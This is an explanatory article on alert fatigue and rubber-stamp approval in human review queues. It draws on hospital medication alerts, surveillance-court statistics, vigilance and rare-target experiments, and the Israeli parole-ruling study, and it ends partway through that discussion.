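# Alert Fatigue and Rubber-Stamp Approval: How Human Review Holds Up as Volume Rises

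## What a review queue is and how to tell whether review works

Human review is a safeguard in which a person checks a warning or approves an action before it takes effect. Hospitals use it when software flags a prescription, banks when a monitoring system marks a transfer as suspicious, and courts when the police want a wiretap. Programmers who work with AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) use it when they get a prompt for permission to run a command. In each setting, the cases form a review queue, a stream in which a person must clear, approve or reject each case before it goes further.

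Human review works only if the reviewer can tell bad cases from good ones and keeps doing so as the number of cases grows. Two common names for its failure are alert fatigue and rubber-stamp approval. An alert is a warning that a rule or model produces so that a person will look at a case. Alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses to alerts, which observers attribute to exposure to many of them. Rubber-stamp approval is approval that hardly depends on the merits of the case. Unlike alert fatigue, it is defined without a suspected cause, and it can have quite different causes.

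One possible cause of rubber-stamp approval is decision fatigue, a change in the quality or direction of decisions caused by having made many earlier ones. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. A well-rested reviewer can show automation bias on the first case of the morning, so a rest break might cure decision fatigue without reducing automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often install a system because they expect it to decide better than human experts, then appoint those experts to catch its mistakes. It also cites operators who did catch such mistakes, so automation bias is not inevitable.

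### How a case moves through the queue

In a review queue, cases reach the reviewer one at a time. The reviewer sees a summary of each case, such as a drug name with a line about a possible interaction, or a command and the folder it will change. The reviewer decides, the system records the decision, and the next case appears.

A reviewer can act only on what the summary contains. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which a person has to pick out cues that point to a risk from everything else on the screen. Even someone who is trying hard can miss a cue if the interface is poor or the viewing time is too short. People can also miss cues because of gaps in attention, motivation or training. A miss alone therefore does not show whether the person or the screen was at fault.

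Review queues come in two forms. In one, the reviewer responds to a warning about something already under way. For example, a doctor orders a drug, an alert appears, and the doctor either changes the order or proceeds. Proceeding despite an alert is called an override. In the other form, the reviewer responds to a request, and nothing happens until the reviewer approves it.

Warnings and requests differ in their default outcome, which is what happens to a case if the reviewer does only the minimum. For a warning, the minimum is to dismiss or ignore it, and the action goes ahead. For a request, the default outcome depends on the minimum that the system accepts. If the reviewer may leave a request unanswered, the action stays blocked by default. But if the reviewer has to empty the queue, and approval takes one click while rejection takes a written reason, the default outcome is approval, even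 under a rule that "a human must approve every action."

Some decisions in a queue are consequential, meaning that an error would seriously harm someone or be hard to undo. The detection rate is the share of real problems that the reviewer stops. Review capacity is the number of cases a person can review in a day while keeping a stated detection rate. Without a stated detection rate, capacity has no meaningful upper limit, since anyone can click "approve" several thousand times a day.

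### Why accurate detectors produce mostly false alerts

Whether an alert deserves attention depends on its precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Precision depends in turn on the base rate, the share of all cases that really contain a problem. Let p be the base rate, s the share of real problems that the system flags, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Real problems then contribute sp to the pile of alerts, harmless cases contribute f(1 − p), and

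precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a system flags 90% of real problems and 10% of harmless cases, and 1% of all cases are bad. Among 10,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reviewer receives 1,080 alerts, of which 90 are real, so precision is about 8%, or eleven false alerts for every true one.

Lowering f improves precision more than raising s does here. Raising s from 90% to 100% lifts precision only to about 9%, while halving f to 5% lifts it to about 15%. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to roughly 0.9%, less than a tenth of its starting value. If the problem becomes ten times rarer and the detector stays the same, precision drops below 1%.

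Hospitals do see figures like these. An article from Pharmaceutical Press cites a study of an emergency department in which only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and their response was right in most cases. With precision that low, a clinician who dismissed every alert unread would be correct about 93% of the time. Good judgment and total inattention would therefore both produce a high override rate, and telling them apart requires knowing how staff responded to the 28 appropriate alerts.

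### Two reviewers who both approve 97%

Approval rates have the same defect. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer lets through, harmful or not. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 20 of them are harmful. Two reviewers each reject 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. One reads carefully and catches 18 of the 20 harmful requests, while the other picks 30 at random to reject.

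| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful requests rejected | 18 | 0.6 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 12 | 29.4 |
| Harmful requests let through | 2 | 19.4 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 3% |

The random reviewer has about a 54% chance of catching nothing, yet a manager who sees only approval rates cannot tell these two people apart. Even a perfect reviewer would not stand out much, with an approval rate of 98%.

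The example also shows how to measure whether a decision "hardly depends on the merits," by comparing the rejection rates for harmful and harmless requests. The random reviewer rejects 3% of both, while the careful reviewer rejects 90% of harmful requests and about 1% of harmless ones. Approval is a rubber stamp when the two rejection rates are nearly equal, which can happen at any approval rate, even a low one. A reviewer who rejected half of all requests by coin toss would look strict but would be just as useless as the random reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone cannot show whether they are reading them.

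An approval rate also depends on what counts as a request. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches in foreign intelligence cases, and press reports have often put its approval rate above 99%. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, wrote in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the statistic covers only final applications, which come late in the process. The government normally submits a near-final draft at least seven days earlier. A staff lawyer checks it against the statute, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge reads both and indicates whether to expect approval, conditions, a demand for more information or a hearing. The government then files a final version, amends it first, or drops the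 matter, so most of what one would call rejection happens before the official count begins.

Walton reported that 24.4% of matters submitted from July to September 2013 ended with substantive changes after the court's inquiry or action. He conceded that deciding whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgment call. The two ways of counting still give different results. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included requests for electronic surveillance, and modified eight of them. The federal courts' administrative office, which counts proposed applications and includes those for physical searches alone, recorded 257. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court's approval rate for 2025 is therefore 100% of final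 applications, or 61% if only proposed applications granted without change count as approved.

The lower figure is decent evidence that someone reads the drafts, but it is not a detection rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many of the 257 deserved refusal, and neither set of statistics includes that number.

### Four ways to measure the quality of review

A seeded test supplies the missing number: someone secretly places a known bad case in the queue and records whether the reviewer stops it. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so a wrong approval did no damage.

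A seeded test measures detection directly, but only for the kinds of cases its designers thought to plant. Blatant commands are easier to spot than subtle ones, so a detection rate for blatant cases may overstate a reviewer's ability. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which might have made them more careful. They also worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, and having nothing of their own at stake might have reduced their care. Each tester saw only one seeded case, which is enough to estimate a rate for the group but almost useless for judging one person. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded cases, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate still runs from roughly 68% to 99%. Planting many more cases would narrow that range, but it would also make the test less like the real job by raising the share of bad cases the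 reviewer sees.

A later audit examines real cases after the decision, with more time and more documents than the reviewer had. In 2021, for example, the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) published an audit of 29 applications that the surveillance court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. Under its internal Woods Procedures, the FBI is supposed to check the factual accuracy of each application and keep the supporting documents in a file. The Justice Department reviewed the 29 applications and notified the court of 209 errors, four of which it deemed material. DOJ OIG found over 200 further statements for which the file lacked adequate support, although the FBI and the department later located that support elsewhere. Among more than 7,000 applications authorised from January 2015 to March 2020, the file was missing in whole or in part for 183.

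Neither way of counting the approval rate could have revealed this. DOJ OIG concluded that the findings raised serious questions about supervisory review inside the FBI, a step the court's statistics do not cover. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the errors as mostly technical and noted that none had affected the ruling on any application. Both readings fit the facts, because a flawed record can still support a correct decision. The paperwork audit is therefore firm evidence that a check failed to operate as designed, but much weaker evidence that better checking would have changed an outcome.

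Reversals on appeal, like audits, can reveal bad decisions, but an appeal court sees only the cases that somebody contests. If the people harmed by a bad decision never learn of it or cannot afford a lawyer, the reversal rate stays low no matter how poor the decisions are. Audits and appeals are also slow. Some of the applications that DOJ OIG examined were about six years old when its report came out.

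Time spent per case is easier to collect, because most systems log it automatically. It is mainly useful for ruling out careful review. A person who clears 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 29 seconds on each, so if a case file takes five minutes to read, most of the files went unread. Long times don't show that review was careful, because the reviewer may have been away from the desk while the case was open. Short times are ambiguous too when the reviewer is an expert and the case is easy.

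The last of the four methods, and the only one aimed at the effect of volume itself, is to track how outcomes change with workload. If the same people make worse decisions on heavy days than on light ones, and the mix of cases is the same, volume is probably part of the cause. Ancker, Edwards and Nosal (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, applied this method to the records of primary care clinicians. The clinicians were more likely to override alerts when a single patient triggered several, but overrides showed no relation to the clinicians' overall workload or to how often they had seen the same alert before. This fits poorly with a simple account in which each additional alert wears the reader down a little further.

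The condition about the mix of cases is hard to meet in records of ordinary work. A patient who sets off many alerts is likely to be on many drugs, and their doctor may have good reasons to proceed. Randomly assigning workload would solve this problem, but few workplaces allow it. An override may also be right or wrong, so a study of workload needs a separate judgment of decision quality to show that review gets worse as volume rises.

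### How researchers measure alert fatigue

The term "alert fatigue" is in everyday use in medicine, but reviews of clinical alerts rarely define how to detect it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts that software shows to clinicians. Only one reported an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That definition used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes the link between the two that a study would need to test.

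The other reviews reported numbers that readers tend to take as signs of fatigue. Twelve of the 22 gave the quantity of alerts and ten gave override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. These exact counts deserve little weight, because Ray and colleagues did not check how much the reviews' underlying studies overlapped and rated most of the reviews as medium in quality. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) also found no consistent measure of alert fatigue, and *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) noted that the related term "alarm fatigue" has no agreed definition.

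Ray and colleagues discuss an example that shows why the choice of terms matters in practice. In one study of prescribing, override rates varied widely by type of alert. Drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, but not the highest rate of overrides overall. If clinicians were just worn out, they would probably dismiss every type at a similar rate. The pattern fits better with clinicians underestimating the danger of drug interactions, perhaps because the warnings display it badly. More selective, and therefore fewer, alerts would address fatigue, but misjudgment calls for a clearer display of severity, and cutting alerts might then do harm by removing some of the true ones.

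Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained decrease in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people engage with alerts. Justified overrides don't count as fatigue because they are appropriate responses, and requiring a sustained decrease excludes a bad week or a seasonal rush. They call the proposal hypothetical and say that it rests on their reading of the concept and has not yet been validated.

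*Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* (Wan, Satybaldy and colleagues, 2020) uses an older kind of definition, in which alert fatigue is a mental state that arises when alerts take too much time and mental energy, and that can lead clinicians to ignore relevant warnings. By that definition, a clinician could be fatigued and still respond correctly. The behavioural definition is more practical because a hospital can measure fatigue from its records, provided someone judges which responses were appropriate. But it counts only a decline from a baseline. A clinician who ignored a badly tuned system's warnings from the first day in a job would show no decline and therefore no alert fatigue, even though patients ran the same risk.

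## When most alerts are false: medication warnings in hospitals

Since at least 2000, researchers have measured how often doctors override medication alerts, and they have usually found rates of about 80% or more. These findings have led to a long debate about whether doctors stop heeding warnings because there are too many or because most are wrong.

### One prescription, from the order to the pharmacy

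Suppose a doctor in intensive care orders ondansetron, a drug for nausea, for a patient who already takes the antidepressant citalopram. The prescribing software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies and test results. Both drugs can disturb heart rhythm, so the software has a rule for this pair and interrupts the order with a pop-up. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the alert.

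In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018), Rehr, Wong and colleagues studied the intensive care units of a large American teaching hospital. Doctors could override an alert without explanation or choose a stock reason such as "Will monitor," "Patient tolerated before" or "Inaccurate warning." Anyone who chose a stock reason could not add a comment, so the record doesn't explain why they chose it. Over five months, 493 clinicians overrode 26,501 alerts.

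How easily a doctor can get past an alert depends on the level the hospital assigns it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results for three levels at one specialty hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped just under 1%. The default outcome probably explains part of this gap, but the hospital also used different levels for different kinds of problem, so its effect can't be separated out from these figures.

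If the doctor overrides the alert, the order goes to a pharmacist for a second check, which Zhao, Schneider and Decker (2026), in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, describe as a systematic evaluation of how a drug is prescribed, dispensed and used. This check has much the same weakness as the first, because the pharmacist's software produces its own alerts and pharmacists override those too. At one children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026) reports that excessive alerts make pharmacists less engaged and more likely to miss severe warnings.

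### How often doctors override alerts

In the newest pooled estimate, O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Their paper is a November 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90% (interval 85% to 95%).

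Neither average is a good guide to any particular hospital. Rates in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed ran from 55.4% to 95.7%. The 2024 analysis reports an I² of 100%, meaning that practically all the variation between its studies reflects real differences rather than chance. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) did not pool its 23 studies, which covered many types of alert and had override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Even within one of those studies, doctors overrode 94% of drug interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on general wards.

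### Fatigue or correct dismissal

These rates may mean that false alerts turn overriding into a reflex. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this as a form of automatism, in which clinicians override out of habit and miss the true alerts among the false ones. Another explanation is that doctors are rationally dismissing alerts that are irrelevant to their patients, in which case a high override rate shows a fault in the software.

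Some alerts are wrong. Rehr and colleagues found patients whose recorded drug allergies included saline as an ingredient, so the software issued an alert when a doctor ordered a different drug in saline. Someone had recorded another patient's reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which triggered an alert for the heart drug amiodarone. Among the 48 allergy overrides the researchers examined, staff corrected the patient's allergy list only once during the intensive care stay. The other faulty entries stayed in place and could trigger the same alert for the next doctor.

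To find out how often doctors are right to override alerts, researchers have experts read patients' charts and judge each override. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, did this for drug interaction alerts in primary care. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate, a fairly high share for the clinicians most likely to be suspected of dismissing alerts without thought. The other 158 exposed patients to risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger in the nervous system.

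Alerts about kidney function give more support to the fatigue interpretation. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate. In the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues, the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

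A range of 0% to 95% suggests that the experts were applying different standards. Rehr and colleagues counted overriding an interaction alert as inappropriate if it put the patient at risk of the harm the alert warned about, however rare that harm was. By that rule, all 15 interaction overrides they examined were inappropriate. Other research teams accepted "will monitor as recommended" as a good reason to proceed. Pairs of reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but that shows only that they could apply the same written rules consistently.

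"Will monitor" is also hard to classify because it only promises a later action. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts and gave this reason for 33% of their overrides. The log records the same override whether the doctor then follows the alert's advice by ordering the blood tests or forgets to. Poly and colleagues note that nothing in the records they reviewed confirmed that the monitoring took place.

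### Most overrides can be right while doctors miss most real problems

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. One intensive care study in the review by Poly and colleagues reports both the override rate and the share of overrides that were appropriate for several types of alert. We can use these figures to calculate an upper limit on the share of valid alerts that doctors acted on.

For every 100 drug interaction alerts, doctors overrode 91.9 and accepted 8.1. Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate, so doctors wrongly dismissed about 16.5 valid alerts. Even if every accepted alert was valid, doctors acted on only 8.1 of 24.6 valid alerts, or 33%.

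| Alert type | Override rate | Appropriate share of overrides | Highest possible share of valid alerts heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 54% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 33% |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 19% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 6% |

The last column gives the highest possible detection rate for problems that the software had already found. For kidney alerts, doctors were right in seven out of eight overrides but still missed at least four out of five valid warnings. The same decisions could therefore be judged as competent work or as a failure of the safeguard, depending on whether one looks only at the overrides or only at the valid alerts.

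The ceilings are valid only if the overrides the experts judged were typical of the rest, and they depend heavily on the experts' standards. Another intensive care study, covering some of the same months, found that 88.8% of dose alert overrides were appropriate. Using that share instead of 43.9% would raise the ceiling for dose alerts from 6% to about 23%.

Override rates are fairly similar across the four alert types, but the share of overrides that are appropriate varies widely. This is roughly the pattern Ray and colleagues would expect from fatigue. Close monitoring could also explain it, since intensive care staff may proceed with all kinds of risky orders because they expect to notice trouble early.

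### Harm after an override

Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm. In the same intensive care study, reviewers counted 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). For drug interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0. Since 82% of the drug interaction overrides were appropriate, the inappropriate 18% would account for about 56% of the events in that group.

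This association probably overstates how much harm better decisions would have prevented. The sickest patients take the most drugs and have the fewest alternatives, so they may have both more questionable overrides and more adverse events. Counting potential events is also somewhat circular, because an expert who thinks an override is dangerous is likely to judge it both inappropriate and potentially harmful.

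Trials that compare care with and without alerts avoid much of this problem. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one cohort study, covering 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed, but the fall in adverse interactions was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.86, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is consistent with a large benefit or some harm. The result doesn't settle the dispute either, because alerts would do little for patients if doctors ignored good ones or if few alerts were good.

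Allergy alerts seem to improve prescribing more reliably than drug interaction alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that prescribing improved in all four studies that isolated the effect of allergy alerts, but in only five of the ten that did so for interaction alerts. Most of the 69 studies failed the review's quality criteria, and few measured what happened to patients.

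### Does the number of alerts matter?

If doctors override alerts only because they are irrelevant, the override rate should not depend on the number of alerts, as long as the share that is irrelevant stays the same. Ancker and colleagues tested two ways volume might matter. One was cognitive overload, in which people with too much information and too little time fail to pick out what is relevant. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it.

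The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records held about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year.

Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the acceptance rate, for example from 20% to 14%. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The finding that overall workload made no difference is based on counts of each clinician's patients and visits per year.

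The result for drug alerts was unclear because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, leaving almost no room for a further fall. The estimated effect of repeated drug alerts was similar in size but not statistically significant once the model included other factors. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as doctors did. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners' shorter training in pharmacology may make them more willing to take the software's advice, which would be a difference in judgement rather than fatigue.

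To look for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a decline, and late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

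Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' average rates, so the 30% figure describes how clinicians whose patients trigger many reminders differ from those whose patients trigger few. It does not measure the effect of one more pop-up on a given doctor, and the mix of cases may also differ between clinicians. Visits per year is also a weak measure of workload because it depends heavily on how many days someone works. A part-time doctor with very busy afternoons would count as having a light load.

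Timing may matter as well. Most of the reminders appeared when a clinician opened a patient's chart. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart with a specific goal in mind, which made an unrelated request a low priority at that moment. A clinician could dismiss a reminder for that reason even if the reminder was correct and the clinician was not fatigued.

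Other studies of alert volume disagree. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review and a later hospital study that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate. Cho and colleagues found that prescribers who had triggered more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with about 70% for other prescribers. Frequent alerts may have worn those prescribers down, but some of them may also be specialists whose judgment about the drugs is more reliable than the alerts.

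Evidence from outside prescribing suggests that volume has an effect but does not prove it. In a trial of public health messages, which Ancker and colleagues also cite, each additional message per week was associated with 41% lower odds that recipients could recall a message's content. The trial randomly assigned recipients to email, fax or text message, but not to a number of messages, so those who received more may have differed in other ways. It also measured recall, and a doctor can act correctly on an alert without remembering it later. None of the observational studies of prescribing can separate the effect of more alerts from the effect of the patients who triggered them.

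### The cry-wolf effect

People tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms have proved true. If one alarm in ten has been real, they respond to about one in ten. This is the cry-wolf effect, and psychologists call the underlying pattern probability matching. Ancker and colleagues suggest that it may explain their results, since repeated alerts are often uninformative. They could not test this directly because nobody had judged which of the more than a million alerts were valid.

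Matching is a poor strategy unless a person can tell the real alerts from the false ones. The detector described earlier produced 1,080 alerts, of which 90 were real. Someone who responds to 8% of them at random will catch seven or eight of the 90 and be right about 85% of the time. Someone who ignores every alert will be right 92% of the time but catch none of the real ones.

Alerts can be worth reading even when precision is low. Reading one is worthwhile if precision multiplied by the harm that a true alert would prevent outweighs the time spent reading. If one alert in twelve is real and each takes 30 seconds to read, a doctor spends six minutes per real problem. Six minutes is little time to spend preventing a fatal reaction but a lot to spend catching a harmless duplicate order.

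Studies of bedside monitoring fit the cry-wolf account. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts, including staff who ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off. Some clinicians in the hospital interviews did not feel worn out by poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them, but they also lost whatever protection those alerts offered. One said, "we don’t rely on those alerts, so there’s no fatigue involved."

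Conversely, people should keep responding to alerts that are usually relevant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a narrow alert about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had been on such a painkiller before and 96% of the alerts for other patients. Given this difference, clinicians were probably reading the alerts, although the study doesn't report whether their overrides were safe.

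Cry-wolf learning doesn't fully explain the intensive care figures. At least 16.5% of the drug interaction alerts there were valid by the experts' standard, yet doctors accepted only 8.1%, about half the rate expected if they had matched acceptance to the share of valid alerts. One possible reason is that doctors rarely find out which alerts were valid. Reviewers counted about 11 potential or definite adverse events for every 100 inappropriate overrides of these alerts. After most of the other inappropriate overrides, the doctor would have seen nothing go wrong and could easily have mistaken the alert for a false alarm.

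## What repetition and rarity do to attention

Hospital records rarely show why a doctor dismissed an alert, because the number of alerts and the kind of patient change together. In a laboratory, researchers can hold the cases constant and vary one condition at a time. Their experiments separate four effects that people often call "fatigue." People become less watchful over a long session, miss more targets when targets are rare, and pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times. Making many decisions may itself change later ones, which is decision fatigue in the strict sense. A rest break might help with declining watchfulness and decision fatigue, but it doesn't make targets more common.

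### Watching for two hours

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed echoes late in a watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth designed an experiment to find out and published the results in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer jumped once a second, and 12 times in each half-hour it made a double jump, which the volunteers had to report. Double jumps made up only about 0.7% of the movements.

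The volunteers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that the miss rate barely rose, reaching about 28% in the last half-hour. Psychologists call this early decline in detection the vigilance decrement. When Mackworth alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, performance stayed close to its starting level.

Unlike the clock test, a review queue requires a response to every case, which might help reviewers stay attentive. This doesn't seem to protect them fully, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a coding session. The largest trial among professionals took place in English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Both readers normally work through a batch in the same order, so any lapse late in the batch would affect the same women twice. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues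 (2016) randomly assigned batches so that the second reader either kept the first reader's order or reversed it.

The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the second reader read the cases in reverse order and in 0.87% when both readers used the same order. The difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04) is too small to justify reversing the order.

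The trial is weaker evidence that the readers' attention held steady. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers early in a batch and 20% late in it, and that a cancer escapes only if both readers miss it independently. If both read in the same order, 1% of cancers escape early in the batch and 4% late, an average of 2.5%. If they read in opposite orders, 2% escape throughout. So even if each reader's miss rate doubled over a batch, using opposite orders would raise detection by only about half a percent of all cancers. The confidence interval includes gains of up to nearly 5%, so the trial could easily have missed a decline in attention of this size. The batches were also short, with a median of 35 women.

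### When almost nothing is there to find

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images, rather like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The task was otherwise the same, so the lower base rate alone more than quadrupled the miss rate.

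People miss rare targets partly because they learn how long a search is worth continuing. After many empty images, the volunteers gave up sooner, often before they would normally have found a target. In later experiments, Wolfe and others found that people also demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. That trade is sensible when both kinds of error do equal harm, but missing a bomb or a tumour does far more harm than taking a second look.

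Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that some misses were slips of the hand. People who have pressed "no" dozens of times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target. When they let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it persisted in harder searches of luggage images even when volunteers could correct themselves. An undo button may therefore help reviewers with obvious cases but much less with subtle ones.

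The effect also appears among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The sample of 50 cancers is small and the two groups of readers were not identical, but the gap is large.

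In an earlier laboratory study, Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. This result is compatible with the later one if rarity mainly changes readers' threshold for reporting an abnormality. Gur and colleagues measured how well readers could separate abnormal images from normal ones across all possible thresholds, and a reader who becomes more reluctant to report abnormalities can score just as well on that measure while missing more disease in practice.

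The rare-target effect is also a problem for seeded tests. If a manager had tested the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues using only the set in which half the cases were cancers, the manager would have estimated their detection rate at 88%, when it was 70% in ordinary work. A test has to keep bad cases about as rare as they are in the real queue, so collecting enough of them takes months.

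### The same warning again

Habituation is a declining response to something that recurs without consequence. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it can begin before a person has any evidence that the alarm is unreliable.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed images of computer security warnings to volunteers in a brain scanner. Activity in brain areas that process vision dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling after that. The drop was smaller when the warnings changed appearance between viewings. In a longer study, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned volunteers and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell during the week but partly recovered overnight.

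A weaker brain response does not prove that someone will make a worse decision, because recognising a familiar warning may take less effort. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded the warnings less and less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

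Even so, habituation doesn't make people ignore every familiar kind of warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites. Chrome users clicked through 70% of security certificate warnings, and Firefox users 33%. Firefox normally stored the certificates a user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. Habituation could explain the gap, but the browsers also differed in their warning designs and their users.

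The evidence on professionals is mixed. Doctors responded less and less to the clinical trial alert described earlier, while acceptance of the narrow painkiller alert hardly changed. Clinicians may keep paying attention to a warning that is regularly useful, even when it is familiar.

### The Israeli parole rulings

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break.

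Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions drain mental resources and that tired judges fall back on the default, which is to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusal did seem to take less effort. On average, favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes and had written verdicts of 90 words, while unfavourable ones took 5.2 minutes and had verdicts of 47 words. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the matter for a later review, which also preserved the status quo.

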